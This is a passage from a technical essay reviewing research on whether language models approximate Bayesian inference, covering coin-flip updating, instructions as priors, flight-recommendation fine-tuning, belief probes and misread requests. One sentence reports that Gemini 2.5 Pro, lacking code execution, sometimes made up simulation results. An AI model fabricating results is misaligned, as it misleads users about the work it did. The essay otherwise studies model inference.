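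These models are now old, and later results are mixed. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift. The martingale property requires a stable average, but the stability of the later answers isn't enough to prove it.

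### Coins that change

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied how small open models update rather than whether they pass an exact test. Some of the models were only pretrained, and others were also instruction-tuned.

Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on the pretrained models, which mostly gave heads a probability of 60–80% whatever the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%. Including flips in the prompt worked better than stating the bias. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, but some error remained even after 100.

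In another experiment, the coin had a 75% chance of heads for 50 flips and a 25% chance for the next 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin adapted more slowly than the models did, so Gupta and colleagues added a discount factor, γ. After each flip, the modified rule multiplies the counts of heads and tails by γ, then adds one to the count for the side that came up. Every flip counts equally when γ = 1, while a smaller γ gives older flips less weight. After a long sequence, the latest flip has a weight of 1 − γ in the estimate.

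| Model | γ, pretrained | γ, instruction-tuned | Weight of the latest flip, pretrained | Weight of the latest flip, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 12% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 51% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 31% | 9% |

Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight and attribute most deviations from Bayes' rule to poor priors. That is too generous to some of the models. Under the rule fitted to the instruction-tuned Llama, a single head would raise the estimated probability of heads from 0.25 to 0.65. Some forgetting is reasonable when a coin might change, but this much would make sense only if the coin changed every few flips. The researchers also chose γ separately for each model after seeing its predictions, which makes a good fit easier to get.

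*BayesBench* (2026) gave models one coin flip per message and compared their predictions with the results of the formula in the coin example above. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1.

### Weighing a description against examples

Users usually describe a task instead of demonstrating it, so the weak effect of the stated bias matters more for instruction tuning than the coin flips do. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, treat a description as a prior with two properties. *Specificity* is how much the description narrows down the task. *Reliability* is the probability that it describes the right task, since an instruction can be outdated or meant for another task. They measure a description's value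 as the number of extra examples a predictor would need to do equally well without it.

In this theoretical setting, a task consists of d unknown numbers that turn inputs into outputs. If nothing else is known about the task, a reliable description that is as precise as c examples is worth about c + d + 1 examples before the predictor has seen any. With d = 5 and c = 100, that is 106 examples. If the description has a 10% chance of being about the wrong task, its value falls to 4.7 examples, because the predictor has no evidence yet about whether the description is right. Making the description more specific barely raises its value, but examples raise it by providing that evidence. After 100 examples, the unreliable description is worth another 83.5.

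Small transformers trained on this problem came close to the Bayesian ideal. One kind of reliable description was worth 14.3 examples to them, out of a possible 16.1. Without examples in the prompt, they weighted descriptions about as heavily as training had warranted. Networks trained on 90% reliable descriptions gave them a weight of 0.88 even when every test description was correct, and so lost 40% of the possible value. An instruction-tuned model could similarly learn from its training data how literally to take requests, and then apply that habit to users who word things more carefully.

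Nguyen and colleagues also tested six language models on a simpler problem. The prompt listed some noisy numbers and asked for the next one, and a description stated where their average was likely to be. If n examples average ȳ and the description gives a mean of m with the precision of c examples, the Bayesian prediction is

(c × m + n × ȳ) ÷ (c + n)

Suppose a description with c = 36 gives a mean of 510, and four examples average 540. The prediction should be (36 × 510 + 4 × 540) ÷ 40 = 513, which is much closer to the description's mean than to the examples' mean.

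The five models tested without written-out reasoning made far too little use of such descriptions. The descriptions were worth 34.6 examples to the Bayesian reference, and less than a third of that to each of the five models. With reasoning, four of the six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as accurately as the reference. The researchers then gave the same descriptions but stated a lower precision. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B relied on them less, by about the right amount, so these models were using the stated precision and not just copying the mean.

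When the prompt stated a 10% chance that the description was wrong, the reference's value fell to 5.0. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched this with reasoning, but got only about 1 without reasoning. A predictor that never updated its probability that the description was correct would get 0.3, so nearly all of the available value came from detecting when the examples contradicted the description.

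### One pass or written-out reasoning

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same divide on longer problems. In one game, models identified an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. In another, called ProteinWorld, they chose experiments to find out which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. The ProteinWorld prompt included the prior and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods, and the model reported its posterior after each result.

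Without reasoning, all five models tested ended both games giving the true answer a probability at least 0.3 below that of a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments. With reasoning, three recent open models came close to the exact posterior in the simpler version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian program's performance. In the animal game, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own stated likelihoods for up to ten questions.

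A harder version of the task had no exact formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that the task required a simulation, but without a way to run code it sometimes made up the results. With Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

These successes are evidence of explicit inference, like that of CLIPS in the grid puzzles. The claim about amortized inference concerns the answers a network gives in one pass, which are mostly poor. But these failures don't settle the question, because prompts that specify a standard deviation or describe an invented protein are probably rare in training data, and the log-loss theorem guarantees little in rare contexts. A model may weigh the possible meanings of a common editing request well even if it can't do unfamiliar arithmetic in one pass.

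Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's stated probabilities may not come from one stable set of beliefs. They asked three models about related future events and looked for contradictions. For instance, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When the questions came in separate conversations, most models gave contradictory answers in more than half the scenarios for each rule tested. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. So if we ask a chatbot in a fresh conversation how many people who type "fix this paragraph" want a rewrite, its answer may tell us little about the probabilities behind its edits.

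### Task vectors as posterior weights

If a network infers a task in one pass, its internal state might contain something like a posterior. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for one in small transformers they trained on sequences from hidden tasks. In one experiment, each task was a die with its own probabilities for the six faces, and the network saw only the rolls. The other experiments used Markov chains, in which each token's probabilities depend on the token before it, and noisy linear equations.

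Yan and colleagues define a *task vector* as the network's average internal state after a long sequence from one task, minus its average over all tasks. When a network was trained on three tasks, its state partway through a sequence was close to a weighted average of the three task vectors, plus a component for the current token. The weights closely matched the exact posterior. If an editing model represented tasks this way, "fix this paragraph" would produce a state combining 0.682 of the grammar vector, 0.273 of the style vector and 0.045 of the facts vector.

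The researchers then replaced the weights with random ones and checked whether the predictions changed to match. The KL divergence between the network's predictions and those implied by the new weights fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice, and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains. As in Andreas's encyclopedia experiment, researchers could read the state and use it to control the output.

Yan and colleagues call this mode *Bayesian task retrieval*. They found a second mode, *extrapolative task learning*, in networks trained on many tasks. It handles new tasks using statistics from the sequence itself, such as how often each face has come up. The two modes use nearly separate directions in the network's internal state. For the dice, suppressing the task-vector directions removed all the benefit of context on the main training tasks, but only 12% of it on new tasks. Suppressing the directions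 used for new tasks removed 96% of the benefit on new tasks and 4% on the main training tasks.

The evidence from pretrained language models is weaker. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three invented people, and the weight on the right person's vector rose from one third to 0.95. But they had no exact posterior to compare this with, and they didn't alter the weights in any pretrained model. The simple geometry also depends on the data. It broke down for a small network whose hidden tasks were strings of nested brackets, because the network had to keep track of the whole string so far.

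There is also evidence that models can predict well without being able to state the task. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four instruction-tuned models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule, such as one requiring at least two of several attributes to have certain values. The examples ruled out every competing rule, so an exact Bayesian learner would have been certain of the right one. The models often labelled new cases accurately but failed to state the rule correctly, typically because they included irrelevant attributes. They may have inferred the rule without being able to put it into words, or they may have used a shortcut, such as comparing each new case with similar examples, which would be evidence against inference over rules.

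### What a failed exact test implies

A network can fail the martingale test, which is exact, and still satisfy the claim about amortized inference, which is only that its average KL divergence from the posterior predictive is small. If a network's predictions change when someone shuffles examples whose order is irrelevant, they can't all equal the Bayesian prediction. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) prove in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that the average KL divergence is at least half the average squared difference between the predictions for two random orders. If shuffling typically moves the probability of heads by 0.2, the network's average error is at least 0.2² ÷ 2 = 0.02 nats. For comparison, ignoring the wording of "fix this paragraph" gives an error of 0.071 nats.

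They also measured the error directly. After 256 observations of a two-valued sequence, Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits from the Bayesian prediction and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.011 bits away. The researchers had mixed in a small uniform component to avoid probabilities near zero. These errors are small, but with so much data a Bayesian learner and a simple frequency count give nearly the same answer. After 64 heads in 256 tosses, the frequency is 0.250 and the Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior is 0.252. The two differ much more after a single head, when the frequency is 1 and the Bayesian prediction is 0.667. Chlon and colleagues found that the model was closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the frequency count, and that the gap was largest with few observations. This supports the Bayesian account much more strongly than the small error at 256 observations does.

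*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a Bayesian model can be useful even for a system that follows it only roughly, because the deviations show where to look for other explanations. But there has to be a limit on how far the system can deviate from the model, or a defender could describe every failure as an approximation error.

The editing example suggests a test that the approximate claim could fail. Researchers could ask many people who type "fix this paragraph" which edit they want, then compare the answers with the response probabilities of an instruction-tuned model that has had no reward training. If the answers matched the invented posterior, a model with an excess loss above 0.071 would do worse than one that ignored the wording, which would be strong evidence against the claim for this request.

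A low loss on one phrase wouldn't be enough to support the approximate claim, since the model could have memorised how often each edit follows those words. The researchers would also need to vary the evidence, for example by adding an edited sentence or using a less common phrase, and predict the change in the model's probabilities from a prior and likelihood measured beforehand. If the probabilities didn't move, moved the wrong way, or fitted a simpler rule such as copying the latest example, the claim would be wrong for these requests. For models that state their beliefs, *Martingale Score* (2025) offers a related check of whether the initial belief predicts the direction of the update. A Bayesian learner's initial belief can't predict this, because the learner would already have taken any predictable change into account.

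## Experiments on inferring a user's preferences

Researchers can calculate the exact posterior over a user's preferences if they simulate the user, just as they can for a coin whose bias they chose. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models recommend flights to simulated users and compared the models with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly.

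### Recommending flights

Each conversation has five rounds. In each round, the assistant sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, and recommends one. The user then says whether that was the right flight and, if not, which one was. After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without giving it feedback. Random guessing would get a third of them right.

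A simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features. On price, −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights and 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones. To score a flight, the user multiplies each weight by the flight's value for that feature, which ranges from 0 to 1, and adds up the products. The user then picks the flight with the highest score. There are 5⁴ = 625 possible sets of weights, and excluding the one where every weight is 0 leaves 624 users. The weights are the hidden intent z, and the user's choices are the evidence about it.

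The *Bayesian assistant* first gives all 624 possible users the same probability. The likelihood of a choice under a user's weights is 1 if that user would make it and 0 otherwise, so each choice rules out some users. For example, if price and duration were the only features, there would be 24 possible users. Suppose one flight has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.8, and another has these values swapped. Someone who picks the first flight can't have a higher weight on price than on duration, which rules out 10 of the 24. The assistant then averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight with the highest score under that average.

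| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The row for people comes from 720 participants, who each played the assistant for one of 48 simulated users. They improved over the five rounds, while Gemma did not. Giving Gemma 30 rounds didn't help, and asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy only to 39%. The pretrained version of Gemma scored 36%, so ordinary instruction tuning had barely helped with this task.

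Gemma was poor both at inferring the user's preferences and at using them to choose a flight. When Qiu and colleagues described the Bayesian assistant's posterior in words in the prompt, Gemma still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time.

The simulated population is also strange, because as many users like high prices as low ones. A model that expects people to want cheap flights will often be wrong about these users. Among simulated users whose preferences matched those that real people had stated, Gemma's accuracy was about 60%. A sensible prior for real travellers may therefore explain much of the low score, but not the lack of improvement. A Bayesian learner with the wrong prior would still learn from five choices, unless that prior ruled out the user's true preferences.

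These models are several generations old. Evidence on newer models comes from other tasks and suggests that written-out reasoning makes a large difference. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* compares people and a broad set of models with optimal strategies, and finds that extended reasoning greatly improves how models combine evidence but only modestly improves how they gather it. Filbry and colleagues found that newer models came close to exact posteriors with reasoning, but without it they often picked the most probable answer while giving it too much or too little probability. *BayesBench* reports a similar gap for preferences. Larger models identified user types more accurately, but their predictions were still miscalibrated.

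A current model that reasons before recommending a flight would probably do much better than 37%, but that would be explicit inference.

### Training on correct answers or on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. As in ordinary instruction tuning, only the assistant's words counted towards the log loss. In one version of the data, called *oracle teaching*, the assistant always recommends the flight that the user wants. In the other, *Bayesian teaching*, it recommends the flight that the Bayesian assistant would, which is wrong about 40% of the time, mostly in the early rounds, when there is little evidence.

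The table shows accuracy after the fifth round, including on two tasks that the models had not trained on.

| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
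| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, but its features are price, distance to downtown, rating and amenities. The shopping task is less similar because it uses real products with written descriptions. A user might want, for example, a machine-washable shirt in size XL. There are too many possible preferences to write an exact Bayesian assistant for this task, so Qiu and colleagues used models fine-tuned directly on shopping conversations as the comparison. Those models scored 81–84%.

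The models therefore learned something more general than how people choose flights, but it may not have been Bayesian inference. All three tasks present options and then give feedback, and a simple rule could do fairly well on them, such as recommending whatever most resembles the user's earlier choices. Qiu and colleagues did not test such a rule. On flights, the models trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses agreed with it about 80% of the time. This is better evidence of Bayesian inference than accuracy alone, but a good shortcut could also produce it.

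Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, found no such transfer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate Bayesian programs on three tasks: recommending films, working out hidden logic circuits, and guessing a secret word. Models trained on two of the tasks did no better on the third than the original model, and in one case did worse. These tasks have much less in common than the flight and hotel tasks do, and the model also had to choose its own questions. What Qiu and colleagues' models learned may depend on the format that the flight and hotel tasks share.

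Real people, unlike simulated users, don't always choose according to their weights. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights, and the choices matched the stated preferences only 60% of the time. The models trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses improved over the rounds and did better than both the models trained on correct answers and the assistant itself. The assistant probably did worse than they did because its strict likelihood gives a set of weights zero probability after a single inconsistent choice, and no later choice can raise it again. A network that only approximates this rule can leave some probability on those weights.

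### Why the guesses taught better

In oracle teaching, every response reflects what the user actually wants, which is often not true in ordinary instruction tuning. By the log-loss theorem, the best predictor of these responses gives each flight the probability that the user prefers it, given the choices so far. On conversations like those in training, its top recommendation would be right at least as often as the Bayesian assistant's, and could be right slightly more often, because the flight with the highest average score isn't always the one the user is most likely to prefer. Yet Gemma trained this way was right only 61% of the time, against the assistant's 81%, and it came closer to the assistant when it trained on guesses that were often wrong.

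Qiu and colleagues had expected the Bayesian assistant's guesses to work better than correct answers. They think imitating the guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain and to update its beliefs as evidence arrives. They also tested two other explanations on Gemma. The first is that any wrong answers help, by stopping the model from fitting the training data too closely. When they replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, final accuracy fell to 45%. The second is that the Bayesian assistant had an unfair advantage because its uniform prior matched the simulated users. Models trained on assistants with two unsuitable priors still scored 71% and 66%, against 76% with the uniform prior. They tentatively conclude that the Bayesian guesses themselves made the difference.

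The log-loss argument suggests another explanation, which they did not test. A correct answer depends partly on facts about the user that nobody could infer from the conversation, so to the network it is partly random. Suppose 22 people type "fix this paragraph", and the correct answer is a grammar correction for 15 of them, a rewrite for 6 and a fact check for 1. A Bayesian assistant that recommends the most valuable edit would choose the grammar correction all 22 times, so a network could learn this recommendation from one example. If the network had three correct answers instead, grammar corrections would be in the majority only 76% of the time. Training on correct answers and training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses lead to the same top recommendation in the long run, but training on the guesses takes less data.

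Research on *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs, contains a formal version of this idea. Suppose a network already gives the three edits the right probabilities. Its loss on a single correct answer is 0.38, 1.30 or 3.09, depending on the user. If the target is instead the full set of probabilities (0.682, 0.273 and 0.045), the loss is always 0.756, which is also the average across users when the target is a single answer. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) notes that this reduction in variance follows from the law of total variance, and that earlier work had not explained why lower variance should make the student more accurate. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) shows that exact probabilities also reduce the variance in gradient-based training, and its numerical experiments link this to better students.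 According to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the best teacher is one whose probabilities are close to the true ones, which is not necessarily the most accurate teacher.

Qiu and colleagues' models were trained on one guess per round rather than on probabilities, so these results apply only by analogy, but their experiment with random errors fits the explanation. If a flight has probability p of being the user's favourite, it appears as the training answer with probability 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.4p. The most likely favourite is still the most common answer, so the errors shouldn't change the top recommendation in the limit of infinite training data. But they shrink the differences in probability between flights to 40% of their size, which makes the pattern harder to learn from limited data. The fall from 61% to 45% suggests that training was far from that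 limit.

Li and colleagues found something similar with two teachers that both solved every circuit puzzle, one using exact Bayesian inference and the other a close approximation. Students that imitated only the teachers' actions solved 64% of puzzles with the exact teacher and 92% with the approximate one. Li and colleagues suspect that the exact teacher broke ties between equally good questions less predictably, though they had only one training run for each condition.

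Qiu and colleagues tried fine-tuning on more conversations and saw no significant improvement. This counts against the explanation, because more correct answers should have helped if random variation were the whole problem. However, they don't give the number of conversations or say which kind of teaching they used.

The two kinds of training conversation also differ in whether the user corrects the assistant, which could matter. In oracle teaching the assistant is never wrong, so the user never corrects it. In testing the model makes mistakes and the user tells it that it chose the wrong flight, a context the theorem doesn't cover. Bayesian teaching includes many such corrections. The data with random errors does too, and it did badly, but its bad targets may have hidden any benefit from the corrections. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the Bayesian assistant's guesses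 in the conversations but training the network to predict the user's true favourite at each step. If this worked as well as Bayesian teaching, practice with corrections would be the main cause of its advantage.

Training on a Bayesian assistant's guesses also has a drawback. The network that best predicts these guesses puts all its probability on the assistant's next guess, as it would if trained on labelers who always pick the most likely intent. A network trained this way may recommend the right flight more often, but we can't read its output probabilities as the chances that the user prefers each flight.

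### Looking for beliefs inside the models

A model can reach high accuracy by using a shortcut, without having beliefs about the user. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuned models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. They asked whether a model acts like the Bayesian assistant, represents the same beliefs, uses those beliefs, and computes its choice from them correctly. Most of their results are for Gemma.

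Tsvilodub and colleagues counted how often the models made the same choice as the Bayesian assistant in the fifth round. The model trained on Bayesian guesses did so 84% of the time, and the one trained on correct answers 69%. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change these averages, as Bayes' rule requires, though individual recommendations could have changed. When the model trained on Bayesian guesses was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. When the other model was wrong, it gave them 48% and 26%.

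The researchers used linear probes to find out what the models represent. Gemma has 42 layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. A *linear probe* is a simple formula, fitted to many conversations, that estimates some quantity from those numbers. These probes estimated the Bayesian assistant's posterior for each feature, such as the probability that the user strongly prefers cheap flights. The researchers measured the error as the KL divergence between the probe's output and the exact posterior.

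After four rounds of evidence, the probes' error was 0.25 for the model trained on Bayesian guesses and 0.40 for the one trained on correct answers. Ignoring the conversation and giving every possible weight equal probability would have produced an error of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. In the original Gemma, the probes did no better than this baseline. The beliefs became readable between layers 15 and 25.

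A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract the information from the model, but the model itself may never use it. In these experiments, the accuracy of the decoded beliefs did not predict how closely the model's choice probabilities matched the assistant's. The probe could also be doing some of the inference, by combining traces of the evidence that are separate in the model. The same kind of probe found almost nothing in the original Gemma, which was given the same conversations, and this is some evidence against that possibility.

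To test whether a model uses its beliefs, researchers have to change them. Tsvilodub and colleagues took the 500 conversations in which the evidence most strongly favoured one preference, such as long flights, and averaged the model's activations across them. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the model's activations in other conversations. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change when the new belief would change the Bayesian assistant's choice, and otherwise stay the same. The score averages the success rates on these two kinds of case, so a model that never changed its recommendation would get 0.5.

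The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77, and the one trained on correct answers scored 0.52 (0.54 in the detailed results). Inserting random numbers of the same overall size in place of a belief barely changed the recommendations, so the belief's content mattered. The edit had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens at once, because smaller edits had little effect. In the upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the choice.

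This goes further than Yan and colleagues' experiments, which altered beliefs only in small purpose-built networks. The comparison between the two Gemma models is less reliable, because Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and tokens that worked best for the model trained on Bayesian guesses. The other model might use its beliefs at different layers or tokens.

The last test measures how well a model turns its beliefs into a choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the decoded beliefs into the Bayesian assistant's formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, agreement with the assistant rose by 0.02, to 0.86. For the model trained on correct answers, it rose by 0.09, to 0.78. The first model was already using its beliefs nearly as well as the formula did, while the second had less accurate beliefs and also used them less well.

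Moving beliefs between the models supports this. When the researchers inserted beliefs from the model trained on Bayesian guesses into the other model, its score on the intervention test rose to 0.61, still well below 0.77.

Llama's results were similar but weaker on the intervention test. For Qwen, however, altering the model's beliefs had almost no effect, and the explicit formula helped both versions by about the same amount (0.07 and 0.06). The evidence that Bayesian teaching installs beliefs that a model then uses therefore comes from two of the three models.

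Li and colleagues also found that a model could collect useful information but choose badly. In their film task, the user has hidden weights on eight attributes, and the model asks ten questions before recommending one of 40 films. A model that had learned only the teacher's questions and recommendations found the user's favourite film 8.5% of the time. Its questions were fairly good, since applying an optimal calculation to the answers recovered much of the teacher's success. A model that had also learned to write down the estimated weights and a score for each film succeeded 34.5% of the time, compared with 41% for the teacher. For this task, a single pass was not enough to turn the user's answers into a good recommendation.

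### Models that know what users want but don't act on it

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied an intent closer to those behind "fix this paragraph". When people share something they have made, some want recognition and others want criticism. Kwon's messages end with the same words in both cases, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." They differ only in the sentence before, where the person either says they are proud of it or asks to hear the flaws.

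Kwon trained a probe on the model's activations just before it replied. To check that the probe wasn't just recognizing particular words, Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening sentence, trained the probe on seven, and tested it on the eighth. The probe identified the intent perfectly in all six models tested, which had 3 to 14 billion weights. A classifier that only counted words got 48%, which is about chance. In two pretrained models without instruction tuning, the probe was still 99% accurate, which supports the view that models learn to recognize such intents in pretraining. When the message only hinted at the intent, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present, the probe's accuracy was 87% to 95%. The word-counting classifier got 65% on these messages, so the words alone were a better clue to the intent than in the first test.

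Three of the six models often failed to act on the intent. When people wanted recognition, these models avoided unrequested feedback only 57–65% of the time. The rate rose to 85–98% when Kwon added a vector to one layer of each model, in the direction that distinguished the two intents. None of 48 random vectors of the same size had as strong an effect in the two models where Kwon tried them.

However, the intervention also suppressed criticism that people had asked for. In the smallest model, the share of replies that gave requested feedback fell from 77% to 7%. Kwon concludes that the intervention changes the represented intent and not just the model's tendency to criticise, because the direction was nearly unrelated to the one that best predicted whether a reply would contain feedback. But the result would look much the same if the intervention mainly stopped the model from criticising,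 so this conclusion needs more support.

In another test, the sender wanted either sympathy or a solution. The probe identified which one 71–86% of the time, but shifting the models' activations in the corresponding direction affected the replies no more than random changes did. Kwon therefore couldn't show that the models used this information.

Failing to act on an intent isn't always a mistake. A model might infer that someone probably wants praise and still offer a suggestion because it predicts that the suggestion will be useful. Kwon therefore doesn't claim that withholding feedback is always right.

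Kwon's probe also only had to separate two intents that the message made fairly clear. To show that a model has something like the posterior for "fix this paragraph", a probe would need to recover probabilities such as 0.682 and 0.273 from an ambiguous request and track how they should change as the user added clues. Tsvilodub and colleagues could test for graded beliefs because they had the exact posterior for each simulated traveller, but they worked only with flights. Researchers could insert the internal numbers that represent a preference for cheap flights into conversations about hotels. If the model then recommended cheaper hotels, it would have a belief about the user that isn't tied to one task.

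## Rare intents and unfamiliar requests

A person who wants a wrong date corrected may get back a paragraph with better grammar and the same wrong date. The request may never have mentioned dates, or the model may have misread it. Only the misreading departs from Bayes' rule, although the edited paragraph looks the same in both cases.

Suppose a user types "fix this paragraph, the dates are wrong". The probability of this wording is 0.001 if the user wants the grammar corrected (G), 0.001 if they want a rewrite (S) and 0.2 if they want the facts corrected (F). These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones. Multiplying them by the priors gives 0.0005, 0.0004 and 0.02, which add up to 0.0209. The posterior probability of F is 0.02 ÷ 0.0209 = 0.957.

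| Request | People who type it, out of 10,000 | How many of them want F | Posterior for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fix this paragraph" | 4,400 | 200 | 0.045 |
| "fix this paragraph, the dates are wrong" | 209 | 200 | 0.957 |

A model that corrects only the grammar in both cases fails 400 people who wanted the facts corrected. Exact inference would have served the 200 who mentioned the dates, but it would still have failed the 200 who typed the short request, because grammar was the most probable intent. Helping them would take more information, such as the answer to a clarifying question.

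### Telling the two failures apart

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) collects real conversations with chatbots, along with notes on users' reasons for their messages. Three leading models consistently had trouble inferring these reasons. The paper attributes this to the fact that several plausible reasons fit the same text, and the right one often depends on constraints or stakes the user hasn't mentioned. If so, exact inference would also fail in many of these cases. But we can't tell how many from the models' scores, because nobody knows how well exact inference would have done.

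Instructions that leave little room for doubt give a clearer test of misreading. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave ordinary tasks with unusual instructions to five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models had to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, name the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to a sum. Farajidizaji and Raina counted how often each model gave the normal answer anyway, using only items it got right under the normal instruction.

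On reading comprehension questions, the smallest model did this 95.7% of the time and the largest 4.2%. On two sets of science questions, the rate fell from 79.8% and 70.6% to 0.5% and 1.4%. Farajidizaji and Raina took the multiple-choice answers from the probabilities of the first token, so the models could not reason first. A large enough network can therefore give an unusual instruction its proper weight in one pass, at least when the instruction is short and explicit. The one exception to the trend was a set of arithmetic problems, where the 27-billion-weight model returned to the normal answer more often than the 9-billion-weight one.

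Models misread requests more often when the decisive detail is less explicit. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too, although walking is usually sensible for short trips. Models averaged 40% on questions with this kind of unstated physical constraint, and tended to give the answer that would be right for most similar-sounding questions.

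### Why training puts up with misreadings

Suppose a network gives too little weight to "the dates are wrong", and raises the probability of a fact check only from 0.045 to 0.1. The KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive is then about 2 nats. This is a large error, since ignoring the wording of "fix this paragraph" cost only 0.071 nats. But training minimizes the average loss over all examples. If one example in 200 is an editing request of this kind, the wording about dates makes up roughly 1 in 10,000, and misreading it adds

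0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002 nats

to the average. An error of just 0.002 nats on a type of request that makes up a tenth of the examples would add the same amount. A developer watching the average loss would probably miss the problem too, because a test set of 10,000 examples would contain about one such request.

A small training set might contain no examples of a rare type of request. If a type accounts for one request in 10,000, the roughly 13,000 demonstrations used to train InstructGPT would include 1.3 examples on average, and a random sample of that size would include none 27% of the time. With 1,030 pairs, as in the response-tuning experiments, the chance of having none rises to 90%.

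Rare requests affect the average loss much more in combination than individually. A thousand types of request that each make up 1 in 10,000 examples account for a tenth of the data, and if misreading each one added 2 nats of loss, misreading them all would add 0.2 nats to the average. A network can avoid much of that loss by learning one rule that covers many of them, such as giving extra weight to any problem the user names. The average loss gives much less reason to expect accuracy on a request that needs its own rule, such as one containing a word with an unusual meaning in one profession.

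### Measuring the error on rare inputs

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) measures amortization error in prior-data fitted networks, which train on invented tables and then fill in real ones. It compares a network's loss in use with that of an oracle that knows the true task, and splits the difference into three parts.

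*Context error* comes from uncertainty that the input leaves open, so exact inference incurs it too. *Amortization error*, as before, is measured on the training distribution. *Prior error* arises when the tasks in use differ from those in training, for instance because the mix of users has changed. If λ is the share of real cases that the training prior could have produced, then

extra loss = prior error + λ × (context error + amortization error)

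In the editing example, an oracle that knew the intent would have no loss. Exact inference has a loss of 0.756 nats on "fix this paragraph" and 0.207 nats on the longer version that mentions dates, and these losses contribute to the context error. The 2 nats from misreading the longer version contribute to the amortization error, which is the only part of the loss that training directly reduces.

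Nobody can compute exact predictions for the complicated priors behind the best tabular networks. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore built a simpler prior, in which a small random neural network gives each row of a table one of two labels. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the labels, using the existing TabICLv2 design. For comparison, they approximated the exact predictions with very long random sampling runs, with 24 separate chains per test task.

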